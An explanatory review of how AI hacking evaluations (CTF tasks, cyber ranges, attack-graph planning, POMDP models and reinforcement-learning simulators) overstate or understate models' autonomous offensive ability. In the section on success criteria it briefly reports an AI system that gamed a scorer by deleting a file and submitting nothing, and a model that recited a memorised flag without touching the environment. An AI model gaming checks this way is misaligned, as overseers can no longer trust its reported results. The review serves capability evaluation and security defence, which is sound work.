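# How test environments distort estimates of AI hacking ability

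## What a test environment leaves out

Tests of AI hacking ability measure how well an AI model can break into computer systems without a person directing each step. The model acts as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results in a loop. Researchers put it in an artificial environment with a goal, such as reading a protected file, and count how often it succeeds. Developers use these counts when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and governments use them to prepare for attacks. No test environment fully reproduces a real organisation's network, so builders choose which features to keep, simplify or drop. Each of these choices is an abstraction.

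A model's measured hacking ability can vary widely between test environments. In 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several suites of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, self-contained tasks at least once. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a suite built from real software and devices without planted weaknesses. The gap reflects difficulty as well as realism, since FrontierCyber also includes challenges that its builders expected to be extremely hard. The short tasks also varied in difficulty. The model succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% of the time at tasks that required it to avoid detection.

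Most published work uses one of four settings. In a planning problem over an attack graph, a program sees the whole network and searches a map of how known weaknesses combine to reach a target. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole network and must infer its state from the results of its actions. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a purpose-built network of running machines on which an agent can attempt a longer attack.

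### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a sequence of different jobs, and most tests cover only some of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides the sequence into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker first learns about the target (reconnaissance), prepares what the attack will use (weaponization), and gets it to the target, for instance in an email (delivery). The attacker then takes advantage of a weakness to gain access (exploitation), makes that access last (installation), and sets up a channel for directing the compromised machine (command and control). Finally, the attacker carries out the goal of the intrusion, such as copying files out (actions on objectives).

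Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which of these stages AI would make cheaper. They reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and ransomware. They then used records of past breaches and cost estimates from experts to find the bottlenecks in each kind, meaning the stages that require the most time or skill from an attacker. To test the skills needed at those bottlenecks, they chose 50 unpublished CTF tasks built by Pattern Labs. They concluded that existing tests included a good deal of exploitation but often omitted evasion, concealment and maintaining access.

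Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far behind the frontier. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on staying hidden and 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra did better at exploitation than at staying hidden. The two sets of tasks differ, so their scores can't be compared directly. But anyone who judged the whole intrusion by exploitation alone would have underestimated the older model's stealth and overestimated the newer one's. The stage of the intrusion may not explain the gap in Gemini's scores, however. Rodriguez and colleagues suspected that the model did better on the stealth tasks because they needed fewer long commands with perfect syntax.

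Testing one stage at a time also leaves out the work of linking stages together. Suppose an attack needs all seven stages, and an agent has a 90% chance at each, given that the earlier ones worked. It then completes the attack about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). A real attacker may do better by retrying or working around a failed stage, or worse if an early mistake only shows up late. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a suite of multi-stage scenarios, describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the danger. The evidence seems to point the other way, because a test that misses these failures makes a model look more capable than it is. Irregular's conclusion holds only for a model that has learned to chain steps, since tests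 of isolated tasks don't measure that skill.

### What a score measures

Some notation helps here. Let p(m, e, b, s) be the probability that model m succeeds in environment e, with token budget b (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt) and scaffold s (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). A suite with n environments has the score

T(m) = (1/n) · Σ p(m, eᵢ, b, s)

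Real-world ability is an average too, but over the networks an attacker would actually meet, each with a weight w(e) for how often the attacker would meet it, and with the attacker's own budget and scaffold:

R(m) = Σ w(e) · p(m, e, b′, s′)

Nobody can compute R directly, so people use T to estimate it. A test overstates ability when T is higher than R and understates it when T is lower. It hides a difference between two models when their values of T are close but their values of R are far apart. This usually happens because of saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. A suite so hard that every model scores zero has the same effect. R also depends on the attacker, so the same score can overstate the danger from a lone amateur and understate the danger from a well-funded team.

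Limiting models during a test can understate their ability but make the differences between them easier to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and that both choices understate what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates rise so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI accepted the underestimate so that it could compare models, but the two newest models in that analysis still came close to 100% success on the longest tasks.

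### The choices every environment makes

The designers of a test environment decide which actions an agent can take. An agent on a cyber range can usually type any command, whereas a planning model offers a fixed list. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, describes a commercial planning model in which each action stands for one known exploit against one exact machine configuration. A test confined to that list misses any ability to discover a new weakness or talk an employee out of a password. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, similarly conclude from a workshop of 25 specialists that a narrow set of actions can hold an agent below what it could do in deployment. They were writing about agents that defend networks, but the reasoning applies equally to attackers. Simplified actions can also inflate estimates of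 ability, because they leave out the ways real actions go wrong. In several of the models Hoffmann reviews, an attacker never loses access once gained and a failed exploit changes nothing, although a real failed exploit may crash the target.

Internet access can distort results whether it is blocked or allowed. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that blocking it removes help that real attackers have. Allowing it lets the agent look up a published vulnerability in a task meant to test whether it can find a new one.

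A test environment can distort what an agent sees as well as what it can do. Hoffmann's commercial example assumes that the attacker already knows the layout of the network and the configuration of every machine, which removes the work of reconnaissance and makes the attacker look more capable. Hicks and colleagues call some observations "magic" because no real tool could reliably supply them, such as a direct statement that a given machine is compromised. They also warn that a simplified view of the network can hold less information than a human operator would have.

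Most test tasks have a solution because the builders put one there. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of practical exploitation, describes a "presumption of guilt" in CTF suites: the agent works on a machine that was chosen because it is vulnerable. The agent never has to decide which of several hundred machines to attack, or when to give up. Planted solutions can therefore inflate estimates of ability. They can also lead to underestimates, because a neglected office network may offer a dozen ways in where the test offers one, and an agent that misses the planted one might well have found another.

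A model may also remember a known route instead of working it out. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its expected output, including the correct hidden string, without touching the environment. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes an alternative that uses a real system and a fixed objective, with no route supplied by the builders. This removes most of the help but makes failure harder to interpret. Builders who plant a weakness know roughly how hard the task is, whereas FrontierCyber's builders have to predict the difficulty and correct their estimate after models have tried. Current versions of heavily scrutinised software are also harder to break into than much of what an attacker would meet, so a model that scores low on them may still be able to hack softer targets.

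A test's starting point determines which stages of an attack the agent can skip. AISI's cyber ranges begin after the attacker has gained a foothold, meaning access to one machine inside the network. Success from there overstates an outside attacker's chance of a complete intrusion, because delivery and much of the reconnaissance are already done. The same starting point is accurate for a dishonest employee. Gekker and colleagues work through an example of such an insider and drop external reconnaissance from the list of skills worth testing.

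Test environments can leave out both static protections and active defenders. FrontierCyber keeps many static protections, but when GPT-6 Astra broke a common browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, which confines a web page inside the browser. The exploit would not by itself have taken over an ordinary browser. An active defender is a person or system that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way. Hoffmann left defenders out of his models partly for simplicity and partly because he doubted that an intrusion is much of a game between attacker and defender. He thought an intrusion was basically over once the defender noticed it. If he is right, leaving out the defender considerably inflates estimates of ability, because one noticed mistake would end an attack that the test allows to continue.

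The ranges in AISI's May 2026 analysis also had no defenders. The size of the distortion is uncertain, because some real victims have nobody watching and because an unwatched agent has no reason to be quiet. Noisy behaviour in an undefended test is therefore poor evidence that the agent could not have been stealthy.

How long an agent may run has a more predictable effect, and short limits mostly hide ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. Plotting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count shows whether a cap came too early. On 71 CTF tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. By comparison, Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of agents in contests where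 each side attacks and defends, allowed 15 minutes and notes that this limit may understate what persistent attackers can do.

Short limits can also distort comparisons between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, so a low cap can hide part of the progress between generations. A low cap can also exaggerate a difference. When OpenAI doubled the limit on an exploit-writing test from 300 turns to 600, the gap between two of its models narrowed, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

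Generous limits can inflate estimates of ability, most obviously for an attacker who could not pay for the tokens. Simulators are programs that compute the effects of abstract actions without running real machines, and in some of them, retries without a penalty inflate estimates even more. Hoffmann gives the example of an exploit with a 30% chance of success. If the simulator draws a new random outcome for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and it approaches certainty with more attempts. In reality, the 30% usually means that about three machines in ten have the weakness. If the target machine does not have it, every attempt will fail.

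Finally, estimates depend on how evaluators define success. Gekker and colleagues note that pass-or-fail scoring gives zero to a model that gets 90% of the way through a procedure, which hides skills that a human attacker could use. Partial credit can instead overstate the ability of an agent working alone, which has stolen nothing if it stops one step short of the data. Estimates also depend on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but its average success rate was 59%. The average is more relevant for an attacker with a single chance, while the count of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant for one who can try again unnoticed.

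Feedback may also distort estimates of hacking ability. In McFadyen and colleagues' hacking runs, the agents learned whether they had completed the task. Such feedback significantly raised eventual success on two of five benchmarks in other fields, but nobody ran the hacking tasks without it, so its effect there is unknown. An automatic scorer can also reward the wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging test in which an AI system was supposed to reproduce a file's contents but instead deleted the file, submitted nothing and earned a nearly perfect score. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research that found similar shortcuts in flawed CTF environments.

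These effects do not simply add up, because the choices interact. A thousand retries do an agent no harm if nobody is monitoring the system, but they might expose it within minutes if somebody is. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) infers that public benchmarks ignore significant complexities of real attacks, because leading models then scored around 50% or lower on several of them while AI companies were reporting that attackers often used AI successfully. That may be true, but the mismatch is weak evidence for it. Attackers who use AI choose their own targets and can take over when the model gets stuck, so a model that fails half of a set of hard puzzles on its own could still help them greatly against poorly maintained systems.

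## Attack graphs and planning with full knowledge

Long before AI models could attack running machines, researchers worked out possible attacks from written descriptions of a network. Scanners already listed each machine's weaknesses, but they did not show how several minor ones might combine into a serious attack. Phillips and Swiler's 1998 paper, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed the attack graph to show these combinations.

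The method needs three inputs. Attack templates describe the individual steps of known or suspected attacks and the conditions each step requires, such as a particular version of an operating system. A configuration file describes the network's machines, software and connections. An attacker profile lists what the attacker starts with, such as tools or money. A program matches the templates to the network and the attacker, and keeps the steps that the attacker could take there. Each node of the resulting graph is a stage of an attack, such as control of one machine with an ordinary user's privileges. Each edge is a step between stages and can carry an estimate of its cost, duration or chance of success. Any path through the graph is a possible attack. Because a path can join steps from different known attacks, the graph may contain an attack that nobody has described.

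*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) traces how attack graphs became planning problems. Some early graphs showed a person the available steps and their conditions. Researchers then had programs work out every situation that could arise from taking the steps in any order. This soon becomes impractical. If an attacker either controls a machine or doesn't, 20 machines allow more than a million combinations. A 2005 review, cited in *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013), found that most attack-graph algorithms had handled only networks of fewer than 20 machines. Planning programs from AI research can avoid this problem because they can find one path to a goal without building the whole graph. By 2010 Core Security was using planning in its commercial software for penetration testing (attacking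 a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

### A planning problem with three machines

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the starting situation completely and that every action has a fixed effect. Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, define such a problem by a set of facts F that can be true or false, a set of actions A, the facts I that are true at the start, and the facts G that must be true at the end. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts add(a) that it makes true, and facts del(a) that it makes false. The planner can use the action in a state s only if s contains all of pre(a). The new state is then

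s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing all of G.

Suppose a company has three machines, A, B and C. The attacker starts outside the network and wants to control C. The attacker can reach A from outside, A connects to B, and B connects to C. Machines A and B each have a weakness, and A stores a key that opens C. The model has four actions:

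| Action | Preconditions | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | A is reachable from outside; A has a weakness | Control of A |
| Read key | Control of A; A stores the key | The key |
| Take B | Control of A; A connects to B; B has a weakness | Control of B |
| Open C | Control of B; B connects to C; the key | Control of C |

Only six of the 16 combinations of the attacker's four possible gains can occur: nothing, A alone, A with the key, A with B, A with both the key and B, and all four. The attack graph therefore has six nodes, and two paths lead through it. In both, the attacker takes A first and opens C last, but can read the key either before or after taking B. A defender can see from the graph that repairing B, or moving the key off A, would leave the attacker with no plan that reaches C.

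### Why the attacker never loses anything

None of the four actions makes a fact false, so the attacker never loses anything already gained. Attack-graph researchers call this property monotonicity. It makes the computation much easier because using one action can never rule out another. A program can apply every available action at once, add the resulting facts, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. In the example, the first round adds control of A, the second adds the key and control of B, and the third adds control of C. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the program needs at most |F| + 1 rounds and checks |A| actions in each.

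The time needed to decide whether an attack path exists therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Podder and colleagues show that if actions can also remove facts, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning every known algorithm takes exponentially long in the worst case. Core Security's model is even simpler than the three-machine example because, as Hoffmann points out, each action requires control of one machine and gives control of one other. With a single target, finding the best plan is then the same calculation as finding the shortest route on a road map.

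Two small changes to the example show what the assumption leaves out. If taking B permanently crashes A, the attacker must read the key first, so one of the two plans no longer works. If reading the key also triggers a rule that cuts A off from B, the attacker can get the key or B but not both, so C is safe. A model that ignores these losses would still contain both plans.

Hoffmann defends the assumption that attackers lose nothing they have gained, arguing that they usually keep access rights and passwords unless someone detects the attack and ends it. But much of a security team's work during an intrusion is taking access away from the attacker, by resetting passwords or disconnecting machines. The assumption therefore leaves out most of what an active defender does, as well as accidents such as crashes.

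Some models do allow losses, but the data needed to model them may not exist. Podder and colleagues drop the assumption in SPEAR. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues note that their planners don't need it either, although Hoffmann observes that the attack actions in the Core Security model never remove anything. Speicher and colleagues give an example of an action with a 1% chance of crashing its target. But when they generate models from network scans, they assume every machine stays available, because the public vulnerability database they use has no information on side effects.

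### How far planners scale

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues connected two planners to Core Security's penetration-testing tool. Their software translated the tool's exploits and its record of the network into a planning problem, and the tool carried out the resulting plan. The tool had about 700 exploits, nearly 300 of which worked remotely. Each remote exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it supported, so a typical problem had about 1,800 actions.

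On a desktop computer, the faster planner found an attack in a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds, using less than 4 GB of memory. When the attacker had to pass through twenty compromised machines in turn, the plan grew to more than sixty steps, but memory use stayed constant and running time rose slowly. Planning the takeover of half the machines in a 200-machine network took under six seconds. Doubling the number of actions from 720 to 1,440 increased running time by 124% for one planner and 163% for the other.

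These results show that choosing a route through a few hundred machines is easy for a program that already has an accurate description of them. The large test networks were also fairly uniform, with only four types of machine and small variations among the servers. The 25 seconds cover only the search, which began after the tool had gathered its information. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues did execute plans on test networks, but their evaluation reports running time and memory, not how often the plans worked.

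Much of this speed depends on assuming that actions are reliable. Speicher and colleagues cite experiments in which actions could fail and the program had to find the best response to every outcome. Even with a heavily restricted set of actions, this was feasible only for networks of up to 25 machines. The problem is harder still when the network's configuration is hidden from the attacker, as in the partially observed models in the next section.

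### What a plan proves

A plan shows that the attacker can reach the goal if the description is correct and every action works as described. It doesn't show that an agent could have discovered the facts in the description. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) classes one such planner as white-box testing, because the tester knows the network's components in advance. Even the people running the planner may not know the facts. Hoffmann explains that Core Security's tool could not keep track of every machine's configuration, so it scanned the network and gave the planner the most plausible guess. According to an account on the publishing site InformIT, another attack-graph tool will find all attack paths, but only if the scan data are complete.

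A plan also does not show that an agent could exploit the weaknesses it relies on. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a system for designing cyber defence exercises, notes that tools such as MulVAL build attack graphs from vulnerability data without checking whether anyone can exploit the weaknesses. Speicher and colleagues generate models from scans, but the database they used did not distinguish weaknesses that give an attacker full control of a machine from those that only let the attacker tamper with something on it. Their model treats both as full control, which they acknowledge is a drastic overestimate.

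Each added step makes a plan more likely to fail, as each stage does in an intrusion. If each of the four steps in the three-machine example independently has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 41% of the time. But multiplying the probabilities along one fixed path can underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who adapts. Suppose B has a second weakness, also with an 80% chance of success, and a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. An attacker who tries the second weakness when the first fails compromises B 96% of the time, which raises the overall chance to about 49%. Speicher and colleagues score attacks by their best fixed path to save computation, and note that this gives a lower bound on what the best adaptive strategy could achieve.

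A plan also does not show that an attack would go undetected. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues could attach a chance of detection to each action, but in their scenarios the planner's goal was to minimise total running time. The quickest plan might be easy to detect. A detection score would help only as far as the modeller could estimate it, and the estimate would have to account for who was watching the network.

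All of these omissions make an attacker look more capable. The closed list of actions has the opposite effect, because a planner can combine the listed steps in unexpected ways but can't add new ones. *CVE2AP* (2026) observes that people still build most of these attack models by hand, so the list is usually limited to what somebody thought to include. Models built automatically also have gaps. Speicher and colleagues omit every weakness that requires local access to a machine, which removes many of the ways an intruder with limited privileges could gain more. Attack trees, in which a person writes out the possible attacks as a hierarchy, are even more restricted, because they can't reveal unforeseen combinations either.

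Finding no attack plan is weak evidence of safety, as Hoffmann warns. The model only approximates the real system and leaves out some things an attacker might do, so it can contain a route that fails in practice and miss one that works.

### Models built to assess networks

These models were designed to assess networks, so it would be unfair to criticise them simply for being poor tests of AI agents. Phillips and Swiler proposed using attack graphs to judge changes to a network and to test intrusion detection systems. SPEAR looks for changes that leave the attacker with no plan or make the cheapest plan more expensive. Speicher and colleagues compare combinations of fixes, such as patches and firewall rules, to find those that most reduce the attacker's chance of success for a given budget. In the three-machine example, moving the key off A is a good idea whether or not any current attacker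 would have found it there.

Full knowledge is a sensible assumption for this purpose. Defenders want to close a route before attackers learn about it, so overestimating what attackers know is the safer mistake. However, a long list of unrealistic attacks wastes the security team's time. Core Security's practitioners told Hoffmann that the ideal tool would find the same attacks a real attacker would attempt. Caution also doesn't justify the closed list of actions, because it can leave defenders unaware of a real route.

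A planner's success is not a good measure of autonomous hacking ability. In the scaling tests, both planners produced the same plans, apart from the order of some steps, but used different amounts of time and memory. Whether a plan exists depends on the network and the list of actions, and any planner that searches thoroughly will eventually find one if it exists. A success rate on such problems would therefore be very little help in judging which of two agents was the better hacker.

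### Planners combined with language models

Two recent studies gave language models outside help with planning or record-keeping, which offers some evidence on whether planning can be separated from other hacking skills. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheckMate, a system in which a planner tracks the known facts and works out which actions are possible. A language model chooses among those actions, carries them out and translates the results into new facts, so the planner doesn't need a complete description of the target at the start.

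Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now well behind the frontier. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When each system attempted every task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time on all tasks, while Claude Code did so on 75% of them.

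Planning may not account for the whole improvement, because CheckMate also had ready-made actions for specialised tools. To check this, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave Claude Code a searchable library of tools in one experiment and a structured file for its plan in another. Both versions solved all 20 test tasks at least once but cost more and took longer than CheckMate. No version of Claude Code had both the library and the plan file, so the planner's contribution remains uncertain.

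*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Intentest on web-based CTF tasks. Intentest stores verified facts and intended next steps in a graph outside the language model's working memory. It solved 88.2% of the tasks, compared with 44.1% for VulnBot, whose agents share plain-text notes, and 41.2% for Claude Code. All three systems used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These percentages fit 30, 15 and 14 successes on 34 tasks, so the benchmark was small. Most of the gap came from the medium and hard tasks. On the hard tasks, Intentest solved 75%, VulnBot 25% and Claude Code none.

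Wang, Zhang and colleagues then switched off the part of Intentest that suggests next steps from records of past attacks. The system solved exactly the same tasks but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7, which suggests that the advice made the agent faster but not more capable. They credit the graph of facts with the higher success rate, but they couldn't remove the graph without rebuilding the system. They rely heavily on the comparison with VulnBot, which differs from Intentest in other ways, and they call the evidence "corroborating rather than conclusive".

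Another weakness of the comparison is that Claude Code may have failed some tasks because it stopped early, not because of poor planning or memory. Its instructions allowed it to give up on a task that seemed unsolvable, and it stopped after an average of 20.5 of a possible 40 rounds on the hard tasks.

The two studies suggest that some apparent lack of hacking ability is actually difficulty keeping track of a long task, which other software can partly correct. This is one reason tests with a simple scaffold, such as AISI's, can understate ability. A classical planning problem can overstate it, because it gives the agent a perfect record of the attack.

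Attack graphs were designed to find long routes through many machines, which neither study tested. Vulhub's targets each simulate a vulnerability in a single application, and Intentest's tasks were web puzzles. Both systems also keep a form of the no-loss assumption. CheckMate's published procedure adds facts but never removes them, and Intentest treats verified facts as permanent. This does little harm when the target stays the same throughout the test, but on a defended network, a password that worked an hour ago might no longer work.

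## Partially observed models and the simulators built on them

A real attacker starts with an incomplete picture of a network and fills it in by scanning machines and seeing which attacks fail. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2011), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, modelled this process as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) so that a planner could calculate when a scan was worth the time, instead of running every scan first, as Core Security's software did.

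### The parts of a POMDP

| Part | What it stands for in a penetration test |
|---|---|
| States, S | Every combination of machine configurations and attack progress that could be true |
| Actions, A | Scans, exploits and giving up |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that action a turns state s into state s′, for example that an exploit gives control of a machine |
| Observations, Ω | What the attacker can see after an action, such as an open port or a failed exploit |
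| Observation probabilities, O(o \| s′, a) | The chance of seeing o after action a has led to state s′ |
| Rewards, r | The value of a captured machine, minus costs for time and the risk of detection |
| Initial belief, b₀ | The probability the attacker gives to each state at the start |

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. The agent never sees the state, so it uses its observations to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each belief to maximize expected total reward.

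After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b using Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of having ended up in state s′. The formula multiplies it by the chance of seeing o in that state, then divides by the overall chance of seeing o so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that a machine is vulnerable. A scan reports a vulnerability 90% of the time when the machine has one and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Scanning doesn't change the machine, so the sum is just the starting belief. If the scan reports a vulnerability, the new probability is

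(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If the scan reports nothing, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5%.

Whether the scan is worth running depends on the rewards. Suppose an agent gains 100 points for controlling the machine and loses 10 for running a scan. If it also loses 10 for trying the exploit, attacking immediately earns an average of 20 points, while scanning first and attacking only after a positive report earns about 13. If the penalty for trying the exploit is 40, perhaps because a failed attempt is noisy, attacking immediately loses an average of 10 points, while scanning first about breaks even. A test with a small penalty for failed exploits therefore encourages agents to skip reconnaissance, and provides little evidence of how well they could do it.

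The new belief can be badly wrong if the starting belief is. If only 5% of such machines were vulnerable, a positive scan should raise the probability to 19%, but an attacker who started at 30% would arrive at 66%. Repeating the scan may not help. A second positive report would raise 66% to 90% if the two scans' errors were independent. But if the first report was false because of a lasting cause, such as a misleading version number, the second would be wrong too.

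### Solving the model for a whole network

Sarraute and colleagues meant their planner for a company's own testers, so they assumed that the attacker knows how the network is connected but not what each machine is running. They set the initial belief by taking each machine's configuration at the last penetration test and estimating how likely each program was to have changed since then.

In this model, a machine always responds to the same scan in the same way, and an exploit always works if the configuration is right. The attacker is uncertain only about which configuration the machine has. In one example, a machine has eight equally likely configurations and the exploit works on only one. If it fails, the attacker rules out that configuration and gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7. Retrying the exploit would be pointless, so the model avoids the unlimited retries that inflate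 success rates in some simulators.

A failed exploit can also show that a different one is unlikely to work. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012) describes a machine with two programs that may be vulnerable and a protection setting that blocks exploits against both. At first, the exploit against the second program has about a 20% chance of success. Success earns 100 points and an attempt deducts 10, so trying it gains 10 points on average. If the exploit against the first program fails, the protection is probably switched on. The second exploit's chance of success then falls to about 5%, and the attacker does better to give up. A classical plan can't make this adjustment because it fixes every step in advance.

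Solving such a model exactly is impractical for all but the smallest networks. If each machine has C possible configurations, M machines have C to the power M combinations. In the 2011 experiments, a simplified version with eight machines already had 6,562 states, and the solving program ran out of memory while reading its 71 MB description. Exact solving is also difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Even with two states, the probability of one can be any number between 0 and 1. Sarraute and colleagues therefore used a program that approximates the best policy from a selection of beliefs.

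Their 2012 method divides a large network into smaller problems at four levels:

1. It splits the network into clusters of subnetworks, separated by points that every attack on the next cluster must pass through.
2. Within each cluster, it compares individual paths to the valuable subnetworks.
3. Within each subnetwork, it chooses which machine to attack first. Control of one machine gives access to the others without crossing the firewall again.
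4. For each attack on a single machine, it solves a POMDP.

The method starts with the clusters farthest from the attacker and works back, adding the value of whatever lies beyond a machine to the reward for capturing it.

With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the calculation took less than 37 seconds. On networks small enough to solve as a single POMDP, the resulting attacks were worth 1.96% less on average than those from the full model, and 14.1% less in the worst case. The average loss grew with network size, reaching 4.37% at six machines, the largest size compared. The loss on 100 machines is unknown because the full model can't be solved at that size. The shortcuts can only underestimate what the attacker could gain. For example, the method commits to one machine in each subnetwork, although a good attacker might switch to another when the attack went badly.

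Other simplifications make the attacker look more capable. The attacker starts with a map of the network and records from its last penetration test, which an outsider would not have. The risk of detection is only a penalty on each action, so no defender stops the attack. Sarraute and colleagues concede that penetration testing is not really the same as solving a POMDP, and note that it becomes a game between two opponents if an administrator reacts to the attack.

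### From shortest paths to a human hacker

Hoffmann later arranged these models by how closely they resemble a real attacker. He compared them by what the attacker doesn't know and by how much one action can affect another.

| Model | What the attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Shortest path or classical plan | Nothing |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | Whether an action will work |
| POMDP | How the machines are configured |

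On the second measure, the simplest model is Core Security's, in which each action leads from one machine to another. In more detailed models, attackers can also collect other assets, such as passwords, and combine several to make a later step possible. In the most general models, actions can also do damage.

An MDP replaces each machine's unknown configuration with a success rate for each exploit. The rates are easy to obtain because Core Security already kept statistics on how often its exploits worked. However, the rates never change, whatever the attacker learns during the attack. Hoffmann suggests letting the attacker use each exploit only once on each machine, which prevents endless retries but still doesn't update the rates as the attacker learns.

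The MDP also treats exploit outcomes as independent, which can make its estimates too high or too low. Suppose two exploits each work on 30% of machines. If an attacker tries both on one machine, the MDP puts the chance of success at 51% (1 − 0.7²), but if both exploits depend on the same setting, the true chance is 30%. Suppose instead that the attacker must capture two identically configured machines with one of these exploits. The MDP puts the chance of capturing both at 9%, but an exploit that works on one will work on the other, so the true chance is again 30%. Large organisations often set up many machines the same way, so this underestimate could matter a great deal.

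Hoffmann thought even a POMDP fell far short of simulating a human hacker. Its initial belief should reflect what real attackers know, and he called the problem of obtaining that belief "still wide open". Attackers also deceive people, so a complete simulation would have to hold a convincing conversation, and it would need common sense to guess passwords. Language models already have some of this general knowledge. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that they also cope with uncertainty without an explicit model of it.

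Hoffmann also questioned the usual practice of scoring attacks by total reward. The total depends on how many points each machine is worth, and he doubted that users would know how to set those values. He preferred to give the simulated attacker a fixed budget and calculate its chance of reaching the goal. This score is easier to interpret because a security team can choose budgets that match the attackers it worries about.

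### Simulators for training agents

Planning with a POMDP requires someone to supply all of its probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy by trial and error, using the rewards its actions earn. This takes a very large number of attempts, so researchers usually train agents in simulators. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) introduced the Network Attack Simulator for this purpose. The agent chooses from a list of scans and exploits, whose outcomes are partly random. It earns rewards based on the value of the machines it captures.

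Schwartz told his agents only how the network was connected and which scans and exploits they could use. They learned the best attack paths on several types of network, but the methods were practical only for small networks and short lists of actions. A perfect score in this setting shows that an agent can find a good order for prewritten actions. The agent does not have to write commands, interpret a tool's output or repair an exploit that almost works.

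If researchers train and test an agent on the same network, the agent may simply memorise the route. *NASimJax* (2026), a training framework that runs on graphics processors, varies the network between attempts. The agent's goal is to maximise

E₍c∼p(c)₎ [ E(G | c) ]

Here c is a network drawn at random from the distribution p(c), and G is the total reward on that network. This average has the same form as the measure of real-world ability R in the first section, with p(c) in place of the weights w(e). A high average is therefore better evidence of general skill than a high score on one network, as long as networks drawn from p(c) resemble those an attacker would meet.

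The total reward usually gives less weight to later rewards. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) defines it as the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for less than 1% of its full value. An agent trained this way has little incentive to attempt a slow intrusion, even if it could learn to carry one out. Sarraute and colleagues chose 0.95 to save computing time. In one of their tests, raising it to 0.99 increased the solver's running time from 18 to 280 seconds.

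Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulates the part of an attack after the initial break-in, when the intruder moves from machine to machine. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) notes that the simulator is too abstract to represent defensive responses in much detail. A high score is evidence that an AI can choose where to go next in a simplified network, but not that it can break in or deal with a capable defender.

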